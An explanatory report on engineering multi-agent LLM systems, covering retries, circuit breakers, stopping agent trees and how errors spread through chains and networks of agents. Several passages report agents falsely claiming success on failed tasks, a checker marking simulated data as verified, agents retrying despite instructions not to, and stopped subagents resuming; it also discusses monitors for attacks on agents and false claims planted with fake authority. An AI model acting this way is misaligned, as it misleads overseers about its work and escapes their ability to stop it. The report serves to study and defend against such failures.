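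AWS limits retries with a "token bucket", whose tokens are permits to retry, not units of text. Each retry takes permits out and each success puts some back. AWS added this to its software library in 2016, according to its *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*. AWS's *Retry behavior* recommends that all workloads use the retry mode that includes it. In Brooker's simulation, buckets that started full did not empty fast enough when many clients each sent a few requests. Giving every new subagent a full bucket would therefore do little to limit retries across a large tree, and one bucket for the whole task would work better.

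Clients also need to spread out their retries. In a common version of randomised exponential backoff, a client that has failed *n* times waits a random time between zero and the smaller of *c* and *b* × 2ⁿ. If *b* is one second and *c* is 60 seconds, the longest wait is 2 seconds after the first failure, then 4, 8, 16, 32 and 60. If 85 agents failed together and all waited ten seconds, the service would receive 85 calls at once. With random waits of up to a minute, it would receive about 1.4 calls a second on average.

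AWS applies the same method to scheduled jobs, which would otherwise all start on the hour or at midnight. Each machine has its own delay, which stays the same every time, so that any overload follows a pattern engineers can trace. A company that starts many agents every night could stagger them in the same way.

Retries at several layers multiply, so Google recommends that only the layer directly above the overloaded service should retry. If that layer gives up, it returns an error that means the layers above should not try again. In the earlier example, where one failing search led to as many as 54 model calls, this rule would reduce the maximum to three.

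In a system of agents, retrying usually takes the least computation at the lowest layer. A software library can resend one call, while a research agent has to reread its whole conversation before it tries again. But a model may retry even when an error message includes an instruction not to, so the program has to block the retry.

### Refusing less important work

Even without retries, a service can receive more requests than it can handle. Load shedding means refusing some of them so that the service can answer the rest. Google labels each request with one of four levels of importance and refuses the lowest levels first. If a service makes further requests to complete the original one, they inherit its level.

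The same system could work for agents. Subagents working on a report that a customer is waiting for would have priority over those on an overnight code review. The program should set the priority level, because an agent that sees only its own task has little basis for comparing it with others.

If the company gives the 64 source-checking agents the lowest priority, the lead agent may still deliver its report during an overload, but with unchecked claims. The program should therefore give the lead agent a list of the work it refused. Sometimes the program can reduce the work instead of refusing it. According to Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services*, Google Search looks through a smaller part of its index when it is overloaded. Similarly, a researcher could consult two sources instead of four.

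Refusing a request also takes some computing power, and a server can become overloaded just by refusing requests. Google's clients therefore refuse some of their own requests before sending them. A client counts the requests it attempted in the last two minutes (*R*) and the number the server accepted (*A*). It then blocks each new request with probability

max(0, (*R* − *KA*)/(*R* + 1)),

where *K* is usually 2. If the server accepted 200 of 1,000 requests, the client blocks about 60% of new ones. Google warns that this may not work well for clients that send requests only occasionally, which again describes many subagents.

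Orchestrators can act even earlier, before an agent starts. Slack added breakers to the system that coordinates its software testing and releases, so that the system postpones or drops jobs when internal services are under strain. An orchestrator could likewise wait until the search tool is working before starting a research agent.

### When a breaker makes things worse

Breakers can block work that would have succeeded. *Circuit Breakers Are Not Enough* quotes Brooker's objection that breakers turn partial failures into complete ones, and gives the example of a database split by customer name. The part for names from A to H is overloaded, while the others work normally. Opening the breaker cuts off every customer, but leaving it closed gives the overloaded part no relief.

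A search tool could fail in the same way for just one regulator's archive. A single breaker for the whole tool would also stop the price and competitor researchers, which don't need that archive. A separate breaker for each source would avoid this, but fewer calls would pass through each one, leaving less evidence about whether its source was working.

As a compromise, readers suggested to Brooker that the breaker stop only retries. First attempts still reach the parts of the service that work, and retries add no load at high failure rates. This doesn't help if first attempts alone overload the service. AWS prefers token buckets because a breaker switches abruptly between two modes, which makes the system harder to test and can delay recovery. In Brooker's simulation, token buckets seemed to do better at low failure rates but allowed some extra load at high ones.

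A breaker can also cause a second overload when it closes. The price database in the previous section could answer 300 queries a second and received 280. Suppose a breaker blocks calls to it for one minute and the callers save their queries for later, as Nygard recommends for critical work. If they then send all 16,800 saved queries at once, the last will wait 56 seconds for an answer. The callers' timeout is one second, so they will start a new retry storm. Releasing 15 saved queries a second on top of normal demand would keep the load below capacity, but clearing the backlog would take about 19 minutes.

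A half-open breaker can make the return more gradual by requiring several successful trials in a row before it closes, as in Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern*. If many programs have their own breakers, each breaker should also randomize its waiting time so that those that opened together don't all send their trial calls together.

### Breakers for agents whose calls succeed

An ordinary breaker would probably have helped Mandiant's accounting agent, because its formatting tool kept failing. If the breaker had tripped after five failures, the bill at the average cost per call would have been about $17, plus any calls already in progress, instead of $50,000. The same breaker would not have stopped Relux Works's polling orchestrator or the nine-day exchange between Ash and Flux, because their calls succeeded.

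*When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) found the same weakness in published code. In one project, a planner requests a plan from a model and repeats the request if it can't parse the response. The program discards the parsing error, and the model call itself succeeds, so a breaker around the model would never open. The study's tool searched 6,549 agent projects for loops without a reliable limit and reported 74. Reviewers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. The tool can find such loops before anyone runs the code, but the result doesn't show how many it missed.

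A breaker for agents needs other evidence that something is wrong. Four signals are plausible substitutes for errors, and each has its own blind spot:

| Signal | Problem it could catch | Problem it could miss | Useful work it could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending per minute | The accounting agent, at over $800 a minute | Ash and Flux, at 60,000 tokens in nine days | A lead agent that has just started 20 subagents |
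| Repeated calls | An agent retrying a broken tool | A loop whose wording keeps changing | Running the same tests after each edit |
| No measured progress | A checker that keeps finding new objections | Agents that keep completing unnecessary tasks | Research that finds its answer late |
| Repeated rejections by a checker | A draft that never becomes acceptable | False reports that convince the checker | A difficult draft that needs one more round |

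OpenClaw has a similar breaker that responds to a backlog. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*, it warns operators when 25 subagent results are stuck waiting for delivery. At 50, it blocks new subagents until somebody clears enough of the stuck results.

Few tests seem to have run such breakers on working agents and counted both correct and false stops. The closest evidence comes from two studies described earlier. In one, more than a third of the best loop detector's alarms were false. In the other, stopping agents when their model labeled a task impossible saved tokens but also ended some runs that would have succeeded. Neither study tested a limit on spending rate.

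Security monitors give an idea of how serious false stops could be. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a replay of recorded runs in which general-purpose monitors flagged about 70% of attacks on agents, but also 29.3% of harmless runs. If a breaker for runaway agents were equally accurate and one run in 100 was a runaway, it would stop 70 runaways and about 2,900 healthy runs in every 10,000 runs. Even if it stopped only 1% of healthy runs, it would still stop more healthy runs (99) than runaways (70).

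A checker's rejections are useful only if it can recognise a failure. On AppWorld, a set of tasks involving personal apps, Advani found that agents that declare when they are finished claimed success in 75.8% of their failures. Language models acting as judges often missed these false claims because they treated confident wording or long sequences of actions as evidence of success. Simple statistical classifiers ran 3,300 times faster than these judges, so a program could run one on every report. Where possible, it is even better to check directly whether the agent changed what it was supposed to change.

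### What has to change during a pause

A search service can recover during a pause, but an agent normally resumes with the same instructions and conversation, so it will probably carry on as before. The program or a person has to change something during the pause, for example by removing repeated material from the context or correcting the task. The agent can then have one trial round, and the breaker closes only if that round makes measurable progress.

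In one documented case from financial markets, a short pause was enough. On May 6, 2010, an automated program began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures based on the S&P 500 share index. According to a joint report by two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, it sold about 35,000 of them, worth some $1.9 billion, between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market. By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day.

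At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, and CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says the pause gave them time to supply the missing buy orders. According to its testimony, the contract reopened at about 1,056.50 and rose almost 4% to 1,097 within three minutes.

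CME Group had a reason to praise its own safeguard, and a single event can't show what would have happened without it. However, FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a committee advising regulators also concluded that the pause had worked well, though it warned that five seconds might be too short after major news. A comparable pause for agents would have to last much longer if a person had to read their messages and decide what to change.

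### Stopping the whole tree

Sometimes the right decision is to end the task. Stopping the lead agent is not enough, because its researchers and their helpers may continue without it. A program can stop the whole tree in this order:

1. Mark the task as cancelled and refuse any new subagents, model calls or tool calls that belong to it.
2. Cancel every running or queued descendant.
3. Cancel background commands, scheduled jobs and work at outside services.
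4. Wait for confirmation and report anything that did not stop.
5. Undo or record half-finished actions.

If the program skipped the first step, a helper could start four new agents just after the program had listed which ones to stop.

In OpenClaw, an explicit stop applies to all of an agent's descendants and prevents queued ones from starting. The /stop command reports how many subagents stopped and how many did not, and OpenClaw treats an incomplete stop as an error. If a user tries to reset a conversation and some subagents can't be cancelled, OpenClaw keeps the conversation so the user can inspect the remaining tasks and try again. But subagents keep running if the agent that started them finishes or times out.

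Stopped agents can also start again. In Claude Code, a subagent that Claude stopped can resume when another agent sends it a message. Anthropic says that if the user stopped the subagent, Claude Code refuses the message and tells Claude the agent was cancelled. Cloudflare's *Sub-agents* describes a command that stops a subagent and all its descendants, but the subagent restarts the next time its parent requests it.

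Shutting down the whole program may not stop the tree permanently either. After a restart, OpenClaw automatically resumes recently interrupted subagents, even if someone force-quit the program. This is useful after a crash, but a user who shut the program down to stop a runaway tree could find it running again. OpenClaw does stop resuming a subagent that needs recovery repeatedly within a short time. A more reliable method is to store the cancellation with the task and check it before any message, scheduled job or restart can wake an agent.

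Work outside the agents is harder to stop. A background command in Claude Code can keep running after the subagent that launched it finishes its turn. Cloudflare's subagents can start long-running workflows that their parents don't automatically control, so developers have to add a way to end them. Rented servers, like the DN42 agent's, also keep running if someone stops only the agent.

AWS warns that an action may have happened even if the request timed out, so the program should check what the outside service did before undoing anything. Some services let a caller attach a unique code to a request, so that sending the same request twice has only one effect. Amazon's command for renting servers accepts such a code, and a caller can safely retry the command by reusing it.

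In 1987, the database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a way to undo a long transaction that stops partway. They divided the transaction into steps, gave each step a second action that reverses its effects, and called the result a saga. Suppose the heat-pump researchers' task is to subscribe to a price database, upload a customer list to it and email a survey to those customers. If somebody stops the task after the upload, the program deletes the list and then cancels the subscription. The program should run these actions itself, using money set aside for them, because the agent that took the original steps may be the one that went wrong.

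Nobody can unsend the survey once it has gone out, and a correction would only partly repair the damage. The program could hold all outgoing emails until the researchers have finished and a person has approved them, so that stopping it before then would leave no emails to retract.

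## How errors pass along a chain of agents

Budgets, retry limits and circuit breakers restrict how much work agents do, but they can't stop a false statement from spreading, because an agent can pass one on without making any extra calls. If the price researcher reports the wrong price for an industrial heat pump, the writer may base a forecast on it and the checker may approve the forecast. The run then finishes on time and within budget, with no error message.

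### Multiplying success rates

A common calculation makes long chains look almost hopeless. If each step goes right 95% of the time, the probability that ten steps in a row all go right is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

For twenty steps it is 36%. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same reasoning to chains of agents under attack.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, that no later step corrects them and that the result depends on every step. All three assumptions are doubtful for agents.

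Errors at different steps are often related. If each of ten steps succeeds on 95% of tasks, the whole chain can succeed on anywhere from 50% to 95% of them, depending on how much the failures overlap. The rate is 95% if all ten steps fail on the same tasks, perhaps because those tasks are unusually hard, and 50% if no two steps ever fail on the same task.

One error can also make another more likely, because the first stays in the context used by later steps. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes this with a simple model in which the error rate at step *t* is *q*(1 + *k*)ᵗ⁻¹, where *q* is the rate at the first step and *k* is the strength of the effect. With *q* = 5% and *k* = 0.1, the rate at the tenth step is 11.8%. The paper uses the formula to give intuition and doesn't estimate *k* from data.

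Some steps make no difference to the result. If the final answer depends on only four of the ten, the same multiplication gives 81%.

The lack of correction is the biggest flaw for chains of agents, since developers often add a later agent specifically to find mistakes.

### Adding a repair rate

A slightly better model needs two rates. Suppose that at each agent a correct message becomes wrong with probability *e*, and the agent repairs a wrong message with probability *c*. If a share *x* of messages is wrong before an agent, the share afterwards is

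*x*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *x*)*e*.

The share stops changing when new errors and repairs balance, which happens at

*x* = *e*/(*e* + *c*).

With *e* = 0.05 and *c* = 0.20, it levels off at 20%. The table compares this with simple multiplication, the special case where *c* is zero.

| Agents in the chain | Wrong, no repairs | Wrong, with repairs | Wrong, with repairs, if the first message was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
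| 1 | 5% | 5% | 80% |
| 3 | 14% | 12% | 54% |
| 5 | 23% | 15% | 39% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% | 25% |
| 20 | 64% | 20% | 20% |

A chain amplifies errors if the share of wrong messages is higher at the end than at the start, preserves them if the share is the same, and reduces them if it is lower. In this model, the outcome depends on the quality of the input as well as on the agents. If 40% of first drafts are wrong, three agents with these rates lower the share to 28%, but if only 5% are wrong, they raise it to 14%. Adding agents can therefore improve a weak researcher's work but make a strong researcher's work worse.

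The long-run level depends only on the ratio of *e* to *c*, so either halving the rate of new errors or doubling the rate of repairs lowers it from 20% to 11%.

Real rates vary, partly with what the two agents write to each other. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, distinguish between agents that pass on an error, correct it or replace a right answer with a wrong one. They trained a program to read each exchange and estimate the risk of error separately for correct and incorrect senders. It was somewhat better than an established method at telling wrong final answers from right ones, scoring about 0.05 higher on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The agents used very small models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

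### An experiment in which later agents reduced errors

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) measured how errors changed along short chains. They ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three, on ten topics including photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. The agents used GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B. Each agent received the original question and any earlier answers, then wrote a new answer.

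A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or has no support. The researchers split every answer into individual claims, compared each claim with a set of reference facts and had a language model judge whether it was supported. They combined the results into a hallucination score from 0 to 1. Their formulas give even a true claim a score above zero, so a score of 0.27 doesn't mean that 27% of the claims were false. They also measured factual accuracy, or how well the claims agreed with the reference facts.

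| Measure | Two agents, first to last | Three agents, first to last |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination score | 0.413 to 0.345 | 0.422 to 0.272 |
| Factual accuracy | 0.795 to 0.790 | 0.789 to 0.769 |

The hallucination score fell by 16% in the shorter chains and 36% in the longer ones. Accuracy fell too. An agent that removes doubtful claims can lose true details along with them. The researchers tracked claims from one agent to the next. Agents corrected 35% of them, weakened 19%, left 21% unchanged, made 7% worse and deleted 11%. Another 4% had been true until the next agent distorted or needlessly removed them.

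These figures suggest a repair rate of roughly a third. The study doesn't report the other rate in the model, the share of all correct claims that became wrong, so it is impossible to calculate where the errors would level off.

The comparison between first and last agents also has a serious flaw, because GPT-5.3 apparently always went first and LLaMA always went third. The fall in the score could come from the change of model as well as from the chance to revise. GPT-5.3's average score over all its answers matches the average for first agents to six decimal places, and LLaMA's matches the average for the last agents in the three-agent chains.

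A separate test of all six possible orders helps with this:

| Last model in a three-agent chain | Final hallucination score | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-70B | 0.263–0.271 | 0.769–0.772 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.286–0.304 | 0.776–0.781 |
| GPT-5.3 | 0.326–0.338 | 0.789–0.791 |

The last model clearly matters, but seeing earlier answers probably helped too. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.33 when it wrote last and 0.418 when it wrote first, a difference a little more than half the size of the fall in the main experiment.

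In the same study, a single agent may still have been the better choice for accuracy. One agent working alone scored 0.792, compared with 0.769 for the chain of three. A single agent that could consult retrieved documents scored 0.815 (0.798 in another of the paper's tables), although its hallucination score was higher than the chain's.

The experimental plan also includes chains of five and seven agents and chains with planted errors, but the paper gives no separate results for them. The study therefore supports the idea that later agents can repair errors, but it doesn't show whether the improvement levels off in longer chains.

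### Measuring how each agent responds to an error

To improve a chain, a developer needs to know which agents pass errors on. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents REPA, a method for finding them. REPA measures how each agent responds to an error in its input, then combines the responses to predict the effect on the final answer.

1. Run the system on a question, then run it again with an error planted in the input.
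2. Have a language model, the observer, score how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs. It gives a score from 0 to 1 for each of four kinds of error: false facts, hallucinations, claims that don't match their source and irrelevant material.
3. For each agent, estimate how changes in earlier messages affect its input, and how changes in its input affect its output.
4. Multiply these effects along the path that the messages take.

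In the paper's notation, **f** lists the changes that reach an agent from the planted error and from earlier agents. The agent's input changes by *A***f** and its output by *MA***f**, where *A* and *M* are tables of numbers that REPA estimates. They are tables rather than single numbers because one kind of error can turn into another. For example, a false fact in the question may lead a later agent to write something irrelevant.

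With a single kind of error the calculation is simple. Suppose a planted error changes the price researcher's input by 0.8. If the researcher and the writer each pass on 90% of any change and the checker passes on 50%, the predicted change in the final report is

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.32.

This works like loop gain, with growth above 100% and decline below it. But REPA only tracks existing errors, so it predicts no change if nobody plants one, even though real agents also introduce their own.

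Yu and colleagues tested REPA on questions that require information from several Wikipedia articles. They used three Qwen models, with 9, 14 and 122 billion parameters, in six workflows that included a simple sequence, a debate and a hierarchy. They estimated the responses on one set of questions and made predictions for another. Their main measure was a rank correlation between the predicted and measured orders of the set-ups, from least to most affected by errors. A value of 1 means the two orders match exactly.

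REPA's correlations ranged from 0.83 to 0.85 across the three models and averaged 0.84, compared with an average of 0.47 for direct regression, which predicts the final change from the planted one and ignores the agents in between. Knowing how the individual agents respond therefore helps a lot with ranking set-ups, but much less with predicting the size of the change, where REPA's average error was 0.22 to 0.24 and direct regression's was 0.25 to 0.26.

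The observer is a weak point in these results. For the predictions, it received information about the planted error and an instruction not to treat that information as evidence. Yu and colleagues later checked a different scoring method against GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, and found good agreement on false facts (0.87) but less on hallucinations (0.60). They acknowledge that this check doesn't validate the scores behind the predictions.

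In the experiments, when every agent that read the shared input received a false fact, the accuracy of final answers fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. Agents that still had the right information may have corrected the error or outweighed it.

### Repairing one agent

The same approach can help developers decide which agent to fix. When the writer produces poor output, the problem may have started with the writer or with the researcher. REPA estimates how much of each agent's decline comes from the agents before it, subtracts that amount and selects the agent with the largest remainder.

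To test this, Yu and colleagues disabled some agents in systems running the 14-billion-parameter model by replacing their prompts with instructions to return only a placeholder. This lowered accuracy from about 0.32 to 0.17. Each repair method could then restore one agent's original prompt. REPA's choices raised accuracy to about 0.31, more than restoring the last agent, a random agent or the one whose output had changed most. In a separate test, REPA found the disabled agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for choosing by the change in output alone.

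These are good results for an easy kind of fault. A placeholder is plainly missing content, and the observer in this test counted a wrong answer as present, so the test doesn't show that REPA can find an agent that writes convincing falsehoods. REPA also needs a healthy run of the same task for comparison, which a company investigating a real failure may not have.

REPA was also useful for deciding where to add information. Giving retrieved documents to one selected agent raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on average and used 16% more tokens. Giving the documents to every agent used far more tokens and was clearly more accurate only with the 14-billion-parameter model.

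### Why errors survive a handover

A report can leave out the sender's uncertainty as well as its sources. If the price researcher finds two prices for the same heat pump, $9,000 and $12,000, and reports only the one it considers slightly more likely, the writer can't tell that the choice was close. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) argues that standard message formats routinely cause this loss because they carry the sender's choice without the alternatives.

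Asking for a confidence level helps only if it stays attached to the right claim. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) warns that a measure of uncertainty can survive a handover but lose its link to what it describes. A doubt about one price could become a general caution at the end of the report, and the reader wouldn't know which number to check.

Receiving agents also tend to accept what they are given, even when they have better evidence. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave five models the evidence they needed to answer questions or write database queries, and compared their answers with and without a message from another agent. Of the 2,667 items that the models answered correctly without the message, they got 297 (11.1%) wrong after seeing it. The share was 32% in the worst combination of model and task.

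The receiving models mostly copied the wrong answer in the message, doing so in 77 of the 82 cases the researchers examined closely. In many of their written explanations, the models cited the correct evidence and then followed the message anyway. Neither labelling the message as unverified nor telling the model to put the evidence first made a measurable difference where the sample was large enough to tell. Letting the model answer before it saw the message didn't solve the problem either.

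Withholding all messages would be a poor remedy, because removing correct messages lowered accuracy by 21 to 25 percentage points. A wrong message can also be useful, because its reasoning may contain facts the receiver lacks. In one part of the study, wrong messages from a strong model raised scores by 19 points on questions the receiver couldn't answer alone, and lowered them by 23 points on questions it could. So the repair rate depends on what the receiver already knows.

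Errors also become harder to recognise as agents rewrite them. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) gives the example of a researcher agent that reports a company's cost of goods as $71.2 billion when the true figure is $63.1 billion. An analyst agent uses the wrong figure to calculate an 8.3% rise, and a writer agent attributes the rise to supply chain disruption. A reviewer agent then approves the report as sound because it is internally consistent, which is all the reviewer can check without source documents.

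They planted 346 false figures in a chain of this kind and tested whether GPT-4o could spot them at each stage without the sources:

| Output examined | False figures detected |
|---|---|
| Researcher's figures | 72.0% |
| Analyst's calculations | 60.4% |
| Writer's report | 53.2% |
| Reviewer's final version | 50.9% |

A program that checked the numbers against reference data also detected less at the end, 67.1% compared with 91.9% at the start. Both methods missed 23.7% of the planted errors in the final version. Most of the loss came when the analyst and the writer turned the figures into calculations and prose, and the review had almost no effect.

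Some errors disappeared without any checking. In a version that used Gemini 2.5 Flash, 60.7% of the false figures reached the final report. The rest weren't necessarily corrected, because a writer can drop a false cost but keep the percentage that the analyst calculated from it.

The system often contains evidence that an agent has made an error. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs and found such evidence before the failure in 72% of them. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. One checking agent noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. In ten runs, a manager agent introduced the error by giving its team a garbled or different task, and the team never saw the real question.

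Something flagged an error in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed it. Agents typically changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the same problem returned in another form. However, the sample contains only failures, so it leaves out runs where agents did repair an error. A language model labelled the runs. In 59% of the 88 runs where people had already marked the decisive mistake, the model placed the start of the error within one step of it. The study reports no human check of the model's other labels, such as whether contrary evidence was present.

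### What may change with better models

None of these studies tested a current frontier model. Singh and Pawar mostly used models from 2024 and 2025, Yu and colleagues used only Qwen models, and even GPT-5.3 is several versions old, so the measured rates are poor estimates for a system built today. Better models probably introduce fewer errors and may also repair more of the errors they receive.

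Comparisons within the studies suggest that better models reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Gong and colleagues tried four senders whose accuracy ranged from 37% to 85%. The stronger ones caused fewer wrong answers, but their mistakes could still override a correct answer. Yu and colleagues' largest model was the most accurate in every set-up, yet its accuracy fell by 21 to 33 percentage points in multi-agent workflows when all the agents received a false fact. The models that Singh and Pawar tested scored from 51.4% (LLaMA-3-70B) to 87.0% (a much newer Qwen model) at detecting false figures in the researcher's output.

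Some causes don't depend on the model. If a report omits the source of a price, no reader can judge that source. A wrong figure that falls within the normal range will look plausible to any model that can't check it. The Qwen model caught 98% of the false percentages, many of which were absurd, but only 86% of the false dollar amounts.

Better models could have a lower repair rate, *c*, because the errors that remain may be the hardest to spot. Suppose the error rate, *e*, falls from 0.05 to 0.005. If *c* stays at 0.20, the share of wrong messages levels off at 2.4% instead of 20%. If *c* also falls, to 0.05, the share levels off at 9.1%.

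A company can measure both rates on its own system. For the heat-pump report, it could plant a false price in 100 drafts, leave another 100 correct, and count how many of each are wrong after the next agent revises them. The estimates would be rough. If the agent repaired 20 of the 100 false prices, the true repair rate would probably lie between 13% and 29%. The company would have to repeat the test whenever it changed a model or a prompt.

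## How errors spread in a network, and what checks and votes do

An agent in a chain usually receives a claim from one other agent, but an agent in a network may receive the same claim from several. This can look like independent confirmation even if they all copied one source. Suppose the price researcher takes a wrong price from a blog post and sends it to the competitor researcher, which repeats it to the regulation researcher. Three of the four reports that reach the lead agent now contain the same wrong price, all from that one blog post.

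### A model of how a claim spreads

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model a group of agents as a directed graph. An arrow runs from one agent to another if the first agent's output becomes part of the second's context. They follow a single false claim through the graph. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states the claim or depends on it. The group has reached a false consensus if the share of agents that have adopted the claim stays above a chosen threshold for several rounds.

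Their model uses two rates. In each round, an agent that has adopted the claim passes it to each of its readers with probability *β*, and an agent drops the claim with probability *δ*. If *sᵢ*(*t*) is the probability that agent *i* has adopted the claim by round *t*, then

*sᵢ*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *δ*)*sᵢ*(*t*) + (1 − *sᵢ*(*t*)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − *βsⱼ*(*t*))],

where *j* runs over the agents whose messages agent *i* reads. The first part covers an agent that already has the claim and keeps it. The second covers an agent that doesn't have it yet and picks it up from at least one of the others.

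The product in the second part makes repetition powerful. Xie and colleagues estimated *β* at 0.37 for a group in which every agent reads every other. At that value, an agent adopts the claim 37% of the time when one other agent sends it, 60% when two do, and 84% when four do, although the extra senders have added no evidence.

The model also gives an early-warning test. While few agents have adopted the claim, it tends to grow if

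*βρ*(*A*) > *δ*.

Here *A* is a table with a 1 for every arrow in the graph and a 0 elsewhere. Its spectral radius, *ρ*(*A*), measures how strongly the arrows feed back into one another. It is 4 for five agents that all read each other, 2 for a central agent that exchanges messages with four workers, and 0 for a one-way chain, where nothing leads back.

Xie and colleagues fitted the model to groups of five agents over five rounds, with 20 trials for each arrangement. They used a meaningless codeword instead of a false claim, so the agents had no reason to object to it. The fitted rates therefore show how readily agents copy text, but give little evidence of how well they judge it.

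The early-warning test can be wrong in both directions. It predicts no growth for the one-way chain, yet the codeword reached 92% of the agents, because each agent only had to copy it to the next. When Xie and colleagues later added a defence to two systems, the test still predicted growth, but the false claim reached only 4% to 18% of the agents by the end. The test assesses whether a claim would keep growing in a long exchange, and most tasks end after a few rounds. Xie and colleagues call it a heuristic and don't present it as a calibrated predictor of risk.

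### One false claim in six frameworks

For their main experiment, Xie and colleagues built teams of three or four agents in six popular frameworks. They put a plausible but outdated claim into one agent's standing instructions and counted how many agents adopted it. All of them did in five of the frameworks, and an average of 89.2% did in the sixth, LangChain. Several teams included a reviewer or a quality checker, but the claim still spread.

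The shape of the graph affected how fast the claim spread. In a chain, agents adopted the claim one after another. In a team with a central agent, the number of agents who had adopted it jumped as soon as the central agent did. Where all the agents shared one conversation, the claim reached everyone within three messages.

How far a claim spread also depended on where it started. In two frameworks with a central agent, a claim planted with that agent reached every agent, while one planted with a worker reached 15.9% in one framework and 9.7% in the other. Xie and colleagues conclude that the central agent can act as a barrier. But a single worker makes up 25% of a team of four, so if these figures are shares of the team, the worker itself often failed to adopt the claim, perhaps because the central agent never called on it. The low figures may therefore overstate how well central agents filter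 errors.

The near-total spread also depended on where the claim was placed. Models are trained to follow their standing instructions, so they are unusually likely to accept a claim that appears there. In a separate test, Xie and colleagues put a false claim into an ordinary message and measured how often it affected the team's final product. A plainly stated claim almost never did in most settings, though in one it did 46.7% of the time. When the message gave the claim false authority or urgency, it affected the product 77% to 100% of the time in five frameworks and 32% to 52% in the sixth. The rate for an agent's honest mistake is probably in between, since the mistake has no fake endorsement but often appears in a confident report.

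Xie and colleagues also argue, on weaker evidence, that errors become harder to correct over time. They counted the rounds that contained the error before anyone intervened, and found an average of 1.0 for interventions at step 2 and 3.9 for those at step 6. Waiting leaves more to repair, but the count doesn't show whether a late repair is more likely to fail.

### What the factors 17.2 and 4.4 measure

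*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* gives the most quoted figures on this subject, an "error amplification" of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for agents under a lead agent. The first figure does not mean that independent agents make 17 times as many mistakes as a single agent.

The study defines error amplification in two ways. The task-level factor is the share of tasks a team fails divided by the share a single agent fails. The trace-level factor is an estimate, based on the tokens in records of the runs, of how much extra work comes from coordination failures between agents. Both 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level factors. The task-level factors follow from the study's average success rates:

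| Design | Tasks failed | Task-level factor | Trace-level factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 53.4% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 63.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Peers that debate | 52.3% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Lead agent with subagents | 53.7% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Lead agent, with messages between subagents | 54.8% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

A single agent failed more than half the tasks, so even a team that failed every task would fail only 1.87 times as often. Teams of independent agents failed about 18% more often than a single agent, and teams with a lead agent failed about as often as a single agent.

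The mistake is easy to make because the study describes independent agents as propagating errors "to 17.2× baseline". *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) quotes both trace-level factors alongside a theorem about the ratio of failure probabilities. The theorem limits that ratio for independent agents to the number of agents, which was at most four per team in the scaling study's main analysis.

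It is also unclear how useful the trace-level factor is. Independent agents have the highest value for this factor, but they never communicate, and the study recorded no coordination failures among them. In the study's statistical model, the factor had no significant effect on performance once the other measures were included (*p* = 0.658).

The program joined the independent agents' outputs together without comparing them or choosing the most common answer, so their results are not evidence against voting either.

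### Agents that fail together

Agents can agree on something false because they influence each other or because they were likely to make the same mistake anyway. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) treat these as separate risks, conformity bias and monoculture collapse, in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report from Australia's Gradient Institute. In conformity bias, each agent that repeats an error adds to the pressure on the next one, so a group can become confident in a claim that no member was sure of at the start. In monoculture collapse, agents built on the same or similar models can share a blind spot and all miss the same thing, even if they never communicate.

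The examples in Reid and colleagues' report are invented. In one, five fraud-detection agents based on the same model all approve a new kind of fraud, and the system treats their agreement as a sign of confidence. The report explains how such failures could happen but doesn't measure how often they do.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that the errors of more accurate models are more strongly correlated. Two models with no publicly known connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Using models from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent.

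*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared four OpenAI and Anthropic models on 46 difficult science questions. All four got six of the questions wrong, and their shared wrong answers tended to be confident. Agreement between models that are usually right does make an answer more likely to be correct, but it is much weaker evidence than you would expect from the number of models. The paper goes a little too far in warning that agreement between model families is not in itself evidence of correctness.

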